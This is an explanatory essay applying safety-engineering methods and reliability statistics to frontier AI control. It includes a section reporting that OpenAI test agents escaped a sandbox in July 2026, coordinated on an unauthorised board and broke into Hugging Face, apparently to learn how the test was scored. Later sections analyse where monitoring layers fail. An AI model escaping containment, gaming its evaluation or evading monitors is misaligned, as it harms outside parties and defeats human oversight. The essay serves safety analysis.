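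On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew eventually stopped fully countering it, and all 189 people on board died. A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They switched off the electric trim, which disabled MCAS, and landed safely. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right one. That crew also appears to have switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down. Flight data from shortly before the crash were consistent with the trim being back on. MCAS acted again, and 157 people died. The NTSB notes that the three crews responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed.

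### How the classification passed review

The FAA delegates part of its certification work to a unit of Boeing employees. An international panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities examined how this had worked for the MAX. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved in the oversight to assess Boeing's proposals properly. It also found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing's delegated staff.

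The panel's own document, JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), also describes a weakness in the rules. Because the MAX was a modified version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, Boeing had to reassess only the changed parts and the areas they affected. The panel found that this process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their combined effect or human factors. Meanwhile, MCAS grew from a "relatively benign system" into a "much more aggressive" one. Reuters quotes the panel's finding that the certification documents never evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function".

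The Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a similar conclusion (OIG, 2021). The audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The House Transportation & Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) goes further and describes a plan to downplay MCAS. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports that the inspector general concluded FAA oversight needed strengthening beyond the changes made after the crashes. Two of the audit's fourteen recommendations were still open in June 2026, including one to update the rule on modified aircraft.

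With hindsight, one row in a failure modes table could have exposed the problem. An engineer would have listed MCAS activation, the stick shaker and the conflicting readings together as effects of "angle-of-attack sensor reads too high". The safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not include the warnings that would accompany MCAS activation. Even if it had, someone would still have needed to ask what a pilot does when all of them arrive at once, which is an STPA question. The mistake also mattered because the later requirements for design, procedures and training depended on the classification.

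### Do accidents come from requirements?

The MAX is the main example behind Bloomfield and Rushby's claim that modern aircraft accidents come from wrong or missing requirements rather than failed verification. The example fits well because MCAS did what its specification required, but Boeing had no requirement that an ordinary crew be able to control the aircraft when one sensor failed.

The claim can only concern accidents in which the design of the aircraft's systems played a part, since aircraft also crash because of weather, poor maintenance and crew error. Even then, when a system meets its specification and people die anyway, one can nearly always say that the specification should have been different. In 2009, for example, an Air France Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic after its airspeed probes became blocked. The NTSB cites the French investigators' finding that the failure messages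 did not help the crew diagnose the problem quickly. An analyst could attribute the crash to the probes, the crew or the requirements for the cockpit displays.

The MAX is also a partial counterexample. Its approved design included an alert to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In a letter to the inspector general, Representatives DeFazio and Larsen wrote that this alert did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft, and that Boeing kept building them that way after discovering the problem. Verification should catch such a departure from the approved specification, so the letter shows that verification in aviation can fail. It does not refute the claim about accidents, because it does not show that the missing alert caused either crash.

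A narrower version of the claim seems sound, namely that aviation verifies its software so thoroughly that the mistakes that still cause accidents are mostly in the requirements. AI developers have no comparable record of successful verification, so aviation's experience doesn't justify neglecting it.

### Applying the methods to frontier AI

STPA has attracted the most interest for AI, partly because it can include the people and organisations around a model. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that Jatho and colleagues used STPA to analyse two machine-learning systems with fixed uses, one for monitoring prescription drugs and one for recognising faces in criminal justice. The analysis found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

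*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) extended the method to AI control, the practice of restricting and monitoring a model so that it cannot do serious harm even if it tries. The researchers started from a published sketch of a safety case, listed the unsafe control actions, and examined what could cause some of them. They found causes that a less structured analysis might miss. They also observed that frontier AI companies did not describe in detail any structured approach to finding hazards.

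*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that gives engineers prompts for each part of a control loop and links them to properties of AI. The researchers tried it on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Their work covers only a simple control loop and leaves out multi-agent systems and models that modify their own training. They consider it an open question whether the framework could work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.

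Carlucci and colleagues analysed a more immediate case, a frontier developer whose own AI agent writes code inside the company. They based a generic developer on public documents and assumed it already had monitoring, code review and restricted permissions. One loss they considered was people losing control of the company's code or infrastructure. A hazard that could lead to this loss was that the safeguards no longer matched what the model could do. They therefore set the constraint that the company must detect any mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. One unsafe control action was a late order to stop the agent. The order could be late because approval took too long or a warning sat in a queue, even though neither the people nor the software had failed in the usual sense.

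Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods and examined published safety frameworks for gaps in the control structure. They found four important tasks, including pausing or restricting a model, that the frameworks assigned to no named person or team. The documents named somebody with the authority to expand a deployment but nobody with the authority to reduce it. The researchers acknowledge that such people may exist inside the companies, but an outsider cannot tell.

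The other method traces how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to create danger. Staff might grant a few more exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and review more code in the same time. Each decision could be sensible, but together they weaken the safeguards. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code may also check only whether the two match, instead of judging the code independently.

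These findings are hypotheses, because Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and did not confirm that any of the problems occur. They also declined to rank the problems. They used language models to suggest candidate scenarios, which may have skewed the list. Their method for analysing ordinary variation assumes that nobody is deliberately working around the controls, so it would be poorly suited to a model that was doing so. A developer could test much of the list against its own records with little effort, for example by measuring the time between an alert and an intervention.

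They chose not to use failure modes analysis or fault trees. A loss of control could develop gradually, without any part breaking, so an analyst might have no clear event to put at the top of a fault tree. They also rejected numerical risk modelling, in which analysts divide a route to harm into steps and estimate a probability for each. The organisation SaferAI has modelled the misuse of AI for cyberattacks this way, using a standard catalogue of attack techniques and decades of data on real attacks. For loss of control, analysts have no agreed list of steps and no past catastrophes to count. Tests of whether a model tends to misbehave are still too immature to provide the probabilities.

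### A system with no fixed use

All three methods become harder to apply when nobody knows what the system is for. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if an AI system has a specific function, people can predict its hazards from that function and the system's surroundings, and can adapt existing methods to it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for instance, engineers go through a system's outputs and ask what would happen if each were late, wrong or absent. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding "is a lie", "is biased" and "is offensive" to that list. They also recommend imagining how an incompetent or malicious person would behave in the same role. They think this could have helped Microsoft foresee that users would teach its chatbot Tay to produce racist messages, as users did in less than a day.

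The developer of a general-purpose model would have to repeat this exercise for every task the model might perform and every place where someone might use it. One remedy is to limit what the model is used for. A medical adviser built on a language model doesn't need to answer questions about chemical weapons, so its builders can block those questions and remove that group of hazards. This makes the application safer, but it doesn't show whether the underlying model is safe in the other ways people will use it.

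*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* goes further, arguing that nobody could specify exactly what an AI that founds and runs an innovative company should do, because much of its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of. The author's former colleagues, by contrast, knew exactly what their sensor had to measure, how often and how accurately.

One reply is that engineers need to specify only what must not happen. A commenter on the essay proposes using STPA for this and gives the example of a device that lightning must not strike. Its designers can treat "outside during a thunderstorm" as a forbidden state and design the system to avoid it, without describing everything the device will do.

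The essay questions whether prohibitions would be enough for a very capable AI. If the AI obeyed only the letter of a list, it would find loopholes, however long the list was. If developers could make it obey the spirit, they would not need a long list, since "Don't do bad things" would work. Either way, they would need to understand the system well enough to know that it would comply, and nobody does yet.

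The commenter is right that hazard analysis can begin without a complete specification. Carlucci and colleagues describe a state of this kind, a mismatch between a model's safeguards and its capabilities, that is forbidden whatever the model is doing. A designer can keep a device out of a thunderstorm because anyone can see the weather, but an AI developer can avoid this mismatch only if somebody measures what the model can do, including anything it does not reveal in testing.

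## Designing so that one fault does not cause a catastrophe

No hazard analysis finds every fault, so engineers design systems to survive faults that nobody has found. They can build in extra strength, choose what happens when a part breaks, add parts that do the same job, or add a separate protection in case the first fails. Each technique works well against some faults but does nothing about others.

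### Margins and fail-safe states

A safety margin is the gap between the worst load engineers expect and the load at which something would break. The chemical plant's engineers might order a vessel that can hold 80 bar even though they expect at most 45. The difference allows for weak steel, small errors in the calculations and a slow vent.

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, had a generous margin of this kind. De Havilland tested sections of the cabin at twice the working pressure, and they held. But in early 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, one after about 1,300 pressurised flights and the other after about 900. Each flight had stretched the metal slightly, and cracks had grown from the points of highest stress until the cabin burst at its ordinary pressure. The margin protected against excessive pressure but did little to prevent this kind of cracking, called metal fatigue,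 which engineers then understood poorly.

A fail-safe design goes to a harmless state when part of it breaks. Railway signalling has worked this way since the nineteenth century. A small current runs through the rails and holds a relay closed, which allows the signal to show green. When a train enters the section, its wheels divert the current, the relay opens and the signal turns red. A broken wire or a dead battery also cuts the current, so the signal turns red.

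This protects against faults that cut off the current, but not against a fault that supplies it. On 12 December 1988, near Clapham Junction in London, an old wire a technician had left in place touched its former terminal and fed current to the relay, so the signal behind a stationary train did not turn red. Another train ran into the stationary one, and 35 people died. The shutdown system has the same weakness if its vents open whenever a sensor goes dead, because a sensor stuck at a normal reading still appears to be working.

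Some systems have no harmless state to switch to when something fails. A chemical reactor can stop production, but an airliner at cruising altitude still needs working controls, so its designers need a backup that can take over.

### Spare copies and shared causes

Redundancy means having more parts than a job needs, so that the remaining parts can still do the job when one breaks. The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces and needed only one. In July 1989, a fan disk in the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232 burst, and the fragments disabled all three systems, whose pipes ran close together in the tail. The pilots steered by adjusting the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached an airport, but more than 100 people died in the crash landing.

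Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate protections at once. It changes how much protection redundancy provides. Suppose the plant's engineers have given each channel its own pressure sensor and bought better parts, so that each channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If the two channels failed independently, they would fail together on 1 demand in 1,000,000 (0.001 × 0.001), which is a hundred times better than the target of 1 in 10,000.

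The beta-factor model corrects this figure. The factor β is the share of a channel's failures whose cause also disables the other channel. If each channel fails with probability *p*, then:

P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. With β at 5%:

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.000051

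The two channels now fail together on about 5 demands in 100,000. That still meets the target, but it is fifty times the rate expected if they failed independently. At 10%, they just miss the target.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two channels fail together | Three channels fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
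| 5% | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,920 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The last column assumes that a shared cause disables all three channels. Under that assumption, a third channel adds almost no protection once β is above 1%. The engineers would do better to remove shared causes. For example, they could connect the two sensors to separate pipes, so that one blockage cannot affect both, and have different people calibrate them.

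Engineers usually cannot measure β because common-cause failures are too rare at any one plant, so IEC 61508 provides a checklist. They score how well they have separated the channels, how much the designs differ, and how they organise maintenance, then convert the score into a percentage. For sensors and valves, this is between about 1% and 10%. A difference of a few percentage points in their judgement can therefore determine whether the shutdown system passes.

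For a design fault that both channels share, β is 100%. Two identical computers that receive the same readings carry out the same instructions and make the same mistake at the same time. If their program mishandles 1 demand in 1,000, fifty copies would all fail on that same demand. Ariane 5 lost both its inertial units this way.

### Different designs for the same job

The obvious remedy is diversity, which means using different designs to do the same job, so that a mistake in one may not be in the other. The relief valve proposed earlier for the chemical plant is an example, because the force of the gas alone opens it, without any software. The Airbus A320 uses two types of flight control computer, with different processors and software from separate teams.

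Separate teams can still make the same mistake if they work from the same flawed specification. In September 1993 an A320 landed in Warsaw on a wet runway in a gusting wind. Its specification allowed the spoilers and thrust reversers, the main braking aids, to work only once sensors showed that the aircraft was firmly on the ground. One main wheel leg touched down about nine seconds before the other, which delayed the braking aids. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. Another independently written program would not have helped, because it would have used the same definition of "on the ground".

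Diverse software also has a less obvious weakness, which is that the versions may not fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority answer. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether such versions fail independently. Working from one specification, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million inputs.

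Each version was quite reliable on its own. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives the average failure rate as 0.0007 per input. If all 27 versions had failed independently at that rate, two or more would have failed together on about 170 of the million inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so programmers who never speak to each other still make mistakes in the same places.

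Supporters of N-version programming, including researchers who had developed it, objected that the experiment's program was small, that students working alone had written it, and that a proper development process would have prevented or removed many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether versions fail independently and had never concluded that multiple versions were useless. The objections are a good reason not to apply the measured rate of coincident failures to professional software, but assuming independence still requires evidence. Butler and Finelli note that experiments by other researchers confirmed Knight and Leveson's result.

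An example in the same paper shows how much depends on that assumption. Three versions run once a second, and each has a probability *p* of one in a million of failing on any run. The system fails when at least two versions are wrong together. If failures are independent, the probability of this is about 3*p*² per run, or about 1 in 100 million over the 3,600 runs in an hour. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour. An engineer who measures how often each version fails learns almost nothing about where in that range the system lies.

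Experiments also cannot settle how often diverse programs fail together when the software is very reliable, because researchers can observe coincident failures only in programs that fail fairly often. Butler and Finelli therefore conclude that such experiments can show that a model of joint failure is wrong, but never that it is right at the reliability an airliner needs. Three decades later, Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diversity makes systems more reliable, but they think it is very difficult to say by how much, or to show that it helps in a particular case. Engineers should therefore use diversity but not claim much credit for it when they calculate a system's reliability.

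### Guards and defence in depth

A guard avoids some of this difficulty by doing an easier job than the system it watches. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using one when a correct result is hard to produce but simpler to check. A nuclear reactor's protection system reads a few flows, temperatures, pressures and levels of nuclear activity, and shuts the reactor down if any of them leaves the range engineers have shown to be safe. It doesn't need a detailed picture of the core. Because it is so simple, engineers can examine it far more thoroughly than the plant's everyday controls.

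A guard may put a system into a state that does not stay safe by itself. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the protection system shut down the nuclear reaction within seconds of the first fault. But a reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown, and a relief valve had stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut their flow because misleading instruments made them think there was too much water. About half the core melted. The shutdown had worked correctly, but it did not protect against the heat the core produced afterwards.

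Little radioactivity escaped, mainly because a thick containment building stood around the reactor. The building was the next layer in the plant's defence in depth, a principle the US nuclear regulator describes by saying that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) quotes this description and recommends the same approach for AI.

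Layers of protection help only if one event cannot disable several of them. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the reactors shut down as intended when an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. The earthquake also cut off outside power, so the emergency generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site. It was more than twice as high as the plant was designed to withstand, and it knocked out twelve of the thirteen generators, along with much of the electrical equipment needed to distribute their power. Three reactor cores melted. The plant had several ways to cool its reactors, but most needed electricity from equipment at or below ground level.

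In a 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards, diversity or defence in depth in any of the corporate and national AI frameworks they examined. The usual way to reduce a risk was to adjust the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. This has since changed, partly because of an accident.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, could attack computer systems. It ran them in a sandbox, an environment meant to cut them off from everything outside. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably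 carried it out.

A brief independent investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although they should also have been isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

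OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defence in depth among the company's core principles and refers to creating "safety through redundancy". In practice the layers were weak. The agents' training had not made them unwilling to attack an outside company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring concentrated on the work the company considered riskiest and did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools. Safety therefore depended mostly on the sandbox, much as it depended on the single sensor in the fault tree. An engineer counting layers has to count only those that would act on a particular demand, which excludes a monitor that watches other runs.

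Another layer would have had time to work. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI built the new system knowing what had happened.

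Business Today reports that when another model in training reached the internet in September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The network isolation had failed again, but this time a second layer caught the failure. One detection is not enough to estimate how many escapes the monitors would miss.

### OpenAI's layers of protection

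On 18 November 2026 OpenAI described how it now combines four layers:

- Alignment is the training that makes a model less likely to attempt something harmful.
- Sandboxing limits what the model can reach if it does.
- Blocking safeguards stop particular actions.
- Monitoring looks for signs of trouble so that people can intervene.

OpenAI relies on different layers of protection at different stages. During training it cannot yet be sure of a model's alignment, so it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. Sandboxes restrict what the model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and a further boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI says it designed the network controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service would not be enough for a model to get out. It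 also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break through the isolation.

Sandboxing can do less once employees start using a model for their work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that such a model may have access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then depends more on alignment, system-level safeguards and live monitoring. This is reasonable given what each stage allows, but the model gets its widest access when sandboxing, the layer that engineers can examine most directly, is weakest.

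OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the several automated stages of the monitoring layer. Activation probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer reads the agent's reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and serious cases go to people. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that the riskiest activity, including frontier training runs, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer.

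The investigator examines only what the reviewer has flagged, so anything the reviewer misses is unlikely to get a second look. These stages therefore don't provide defence in depth. If the reviewer and investigator each wrongly clear 1 dangerous episode in 20, almost 1 in 10 would get through (1 − 0.95 × 0.95), because both have to get it right. Two independent barriers with the same miss rate, either of which could stop an episode, would let through 1 in 400. The later stages usefully spare people false alarms, but they cannot make up for a weak reviewer. OpenAI partly deals with the same problem at the probe stage by sending for further review a random 5% of the activity that the probes have cleared. That would catch a single missed episode only 1 time in 20, though it would probably catch at least one if there were twenty.

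Once somebody decides to stop a model, the mechanism for doing so is closer to a classical guard. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output across the company's research computers within 35 seconds of the decision. Output also stops if Control Room itself breaks down, so the design is fail-safe in the same sense as the railway signal. It too does not guard against every fault, because it acts only after somebody decides to stop the model, and nobody will if the monitors detect nothing wrong.

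The decision also takes much longer than 35 seconds. OpenAI is moving towards reviewing its riskiest activity at least every 30 minutes. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity, and expects its staff to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30. If every step took its full time, an hour and a half could pass before the work was paused. That would have been fast enough in July, when more than a day separated the escape from the break-in. Just as a vent at the chemical plant must open before the pressure reaches the bursting point, the pause must come before a model does serious harm. Whether it would come soon enough depends on how quickly a future model could do that harm.

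### Protections built from similar models

OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. It mainly argues that protections will then improve as models do. Human reviewers could not read everything that thousands of agents write, and a simple rule would miss an attack that nobody had described in advance. But a model that guards another system is about as complex as that system, and engineers understand neither in detail. The guard may also have the same faults as the system if developers trained both on similar data with similar methods.

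Two studies from 2025 measured how alike models' mistakes are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree 33% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. In that study, models used as judges gave higher scores to models resembling themselves.

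Buying the monitor from another company would therefore help less than one might expect, and perhaps less with each generation. But we can't estimate β for OpenAI's layers from either study, because both tested models on answering questions and judging answers, while a monitor that looks for an escape has a different task from the agent that attempts one. Both studies also predate the present models. The 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face are more direct evidence that many agents can go wrong together, but nobody can say how much of that came from shared training, from facing the same test, or from the messages they sent one another.

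A more capable model could itself be the common cause, because it might be better both at escaping the sandbox and at avoiding notice afterwards. OpenAI points out that monitoring works best when a model writes down its intentions as it reasons. If the model stopped, the reviewer and the investigator would both lose their clearest evidence at once, although they could still see which tools it had used. The activation probes don't depend on what the model writes, so they provide some diversity where OpenAI uses them.

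Developers could measure much of this by copying Knight and Leveson's design. Suppose a company runs two monitors on the same 1,000 simulated attacks and each misses 30. If they failed independently, they would both miss about one attack. If they both miss 15, the second monitor adds far less protection than its own score suggests. OpenAI already tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, so it could count the joint misses without a new kind of test. The count would cover only attacks that someone had thought to simulate. Against other attacks, the safest layers are those that do not depend on a model's judgement, such as a training cluster with no physical connection to the internet.

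## What testing can and cannot show

The shutdown system must fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Engineers can test this by feeding its computer simulated readings of rising pressure and checking that the vents open. The rarer the failure they want to rule out, the more tests they need, and for the rarest failures nobody could run enough.

### Counting failure-free tests

Suppose the system fails on any demand with probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier demands. It then has a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of getting through *n* demands without a failure. For 95% confidence, engineers choose *n* so that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing every test:

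(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the results for the integrity levels of IEC 61508. The same rule gives the figure for aviation's limit.

| Highest failure rate claimed | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence |
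|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 demands | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

Fifty plants that each had one real demand every ten years would take 6,000 years to reach 30,000 demands. But if a simulated demand takes ten minutes, one test rig can run 30,000 in about seven months. Testing can therefore show whether the shutdown system meets its target, provided the simulation is faithful.

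### Why one in a billion is out of reach

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years, so even 10,000 flight computers running day and night would need 34 years to complete the test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

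Testers can shorten the wait if a system handles test inputs much faster than it receives them in service. If it receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing will reach the same level. But a flight control computer reads its sensors at least ten times a second, so testing an hour of flight takes about an hour. Testers also have to check whether each answer was right, which can take longer than producing it.

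Reliability-growth models predict the reliability of a final program by extending the trend in its failure rate as engineers find and repair faults. Butler and Finelli applied this method to published data on six programs and found that testing would still take too long. The failure rate of one program fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the airliner requirement after 23 repairs. But engineers can repair a fault only after it causes a failure, and the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to do so. For the other programs, the last fault they would need to repair would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

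Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that testing and repair improve a program more and more slowly because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and repairing them improves the program less. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and no one can tell from the program's earlier record whether the latest repair did so. Littlewood's cautious answer is to treat the repaired program as new and restart the count of failure-free tests.

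Running several versions of a program together does not solve the problem either. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that engineers cannot simply assume that versions fail independently, so they would have to measure how often two fail together. These joint failures must be as rare as the failures allowed for the whole system, so measuring them takes as long as testing the system directly.

Butler and Finelli show how easily a long test could mislead. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran them for a century would probably never see a joint failure. If they concluded that the versions failed independently, they would calculate a system failure rate of 3 in 10 billion per hour, more than 300 times too low.

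### What a clean record promises

A long record without failures is also weaker evidence of future reliability than people might expect. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993 that if all we know about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, it has only an even chance of running that long again without a failure.

Their argument is Bayesian, meaning that an assessor starts with a degree of belief in each possible failure rate and updates it on the evidence. In the simplest version, the assessor begins by treating all rates as equally likely. A system with failure rate λ survives *t*₀ hours with probability e^(−λ*t*₀), so after a clean record the assessor considers high rates less plausible than low ones. Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over all the rates, weighted by their new plausibility, gives:

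P(no failure for another *t* hours) = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

When the failure-free record is as long as the future period, the chance of getting through that period without a failure is one half. For a 95% chance, the record has to be 19 times as long as the future period. A plant owner who wanted that much assurance about the next 30 years from experience alone would need 570 years without a failure.

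### Adding other evidence

Assessors usually have evidence besides test results, such as how carefully the developers worked. Aviation regulators rely heavily on this kind of evidence when they accept software developed under DO-178C. Littlewood agrees that good practice is necessary, but sees no evidence that it guarantees any particular failure rate. There is little data on how reliably software developed in a given way performs in service. Even good data would give only an average, and a new program could be much worse than average.

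Assessors combined such evidence at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The original target for its computerised protection system was at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The assessors had evidence from the development process, extensive testing and automated analysis of the code. The expert consensus was that this supported a claim of 1 in 1,000 but not 1 in 10,000. They then re-examined the safety of the wider plant and found that 1 in 1,000 was good enough.

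Conservative Bayesian methods make this kind of judgement more explicit. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and assumes the worst case for everything else. Ladkin and Littlewood mention one method that combines a record without failures with evidence that the program may have no faults.

Suppose that before testing, the assessor gives a probability θ that the program has no dangerous design fault. If it has one, its failure probability *p* could be anything. After *n* failure-free demands, the chance of another *m* without a failure is at least the smallest value, over all possible *p*, of:

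[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The worst *p* is an intermediate value, because a very unreliable program would probably have failed already and a very reliable one will probably keep working. If the assessor starts with θ = 50%, the program has at least an 83% chance of running without failure for another period as long as the test. With θ = 90%, the chance is at least 97%, and at least 93% for a period ten times as long as the test. If θ is zero, there is no such guarantee, so the result depends on having a good reason to believe that the program might be faultless.

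That belief is easier to justify for a simple guard than for a complex program. Littlewood therefore suggests combining a complex main system, whose failure rate engineers measure by testing, with a simple backup that is probably perfect. Suppose tests show that the shutdown computer fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and there is a 90% chance that the backup has no design fault. Even if a faulty backup always failed together with the computer, the combined failure probability from design faults would be:

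0.001 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

The calculation assumes that the computer's chance of failing on a given demand doesn't depend on whether the backup has a fault. Littlewood considers this much more plausible than assuming that two imperfect programs fail independently. The engineers would still have to add the chance that the backup physically breaks.

When the reliability target is modest, testing alone may be enough. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes an automated rig at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 tests per second on each processor core. With 32 cores, such a rig could run 4.6 million tests in under eight minutes, the number needed to support a claim of at most 1 failure in a million demands at 99% confidence. For some small programs, it could try every possible input within a day. A guard may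 need even less testing, because testers can concentrate on the inputs that should make it act.

Ashmore also explains why a rough figure is useful. Engineers who put an absurdly low failure rate for software into a fault tree may spend their money on the wrong part. Suppose a program and a mechanical device back each other up, the device fails 1 time in 100, and a separate component fails 1 time in 100,000. If the engineers treat the program as practically perfect, the separate component looks like the main problem. But if the program also fails 1 time in 100, the program and the device will fail together 1 time in 10,000 even if their failures are independent, which is ten times as often as the separate component fails.

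### Where the assumptions fail for AI models

The 3/*p* rule holds only if the tests are drawn from the same mix of situations as real use, testers can detect every failure, and the system's failure probability stays constant. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that test inputs and real inputs have identical distributions. They give the example of a program that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If that combination never appears in the program's record but occasionally arises in its new use, the program will fail there, however long it worked before.

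A general-purpose AI model has no fixed mix of uses to draw tests from. People give a more capable model new tasks, and attackers search for the rare inputs that defeat its safeguards. Tests may also depend on one another. When 1,200 agents exchange messages, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, their run is closer to one test than to 1,200 independent tests.

Failures are hard to detect when the output is an essay, a program or a long series of actions. Developers often use another model as a grader, and the grader makes mistakes. If it misses half of all failures, 30,000 tests without a reported failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 5,000. Both the grader and a human reviewer could miss a hidden weakness in code.

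AI systems also change as developers retrain models, rewrite their standing instructions and connect them to new tools. Under Littlewood's cautious rule, each change would reset the count. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one OpenAI model than between that model and its successor. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation.

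### Estimating rare behaviour in language models

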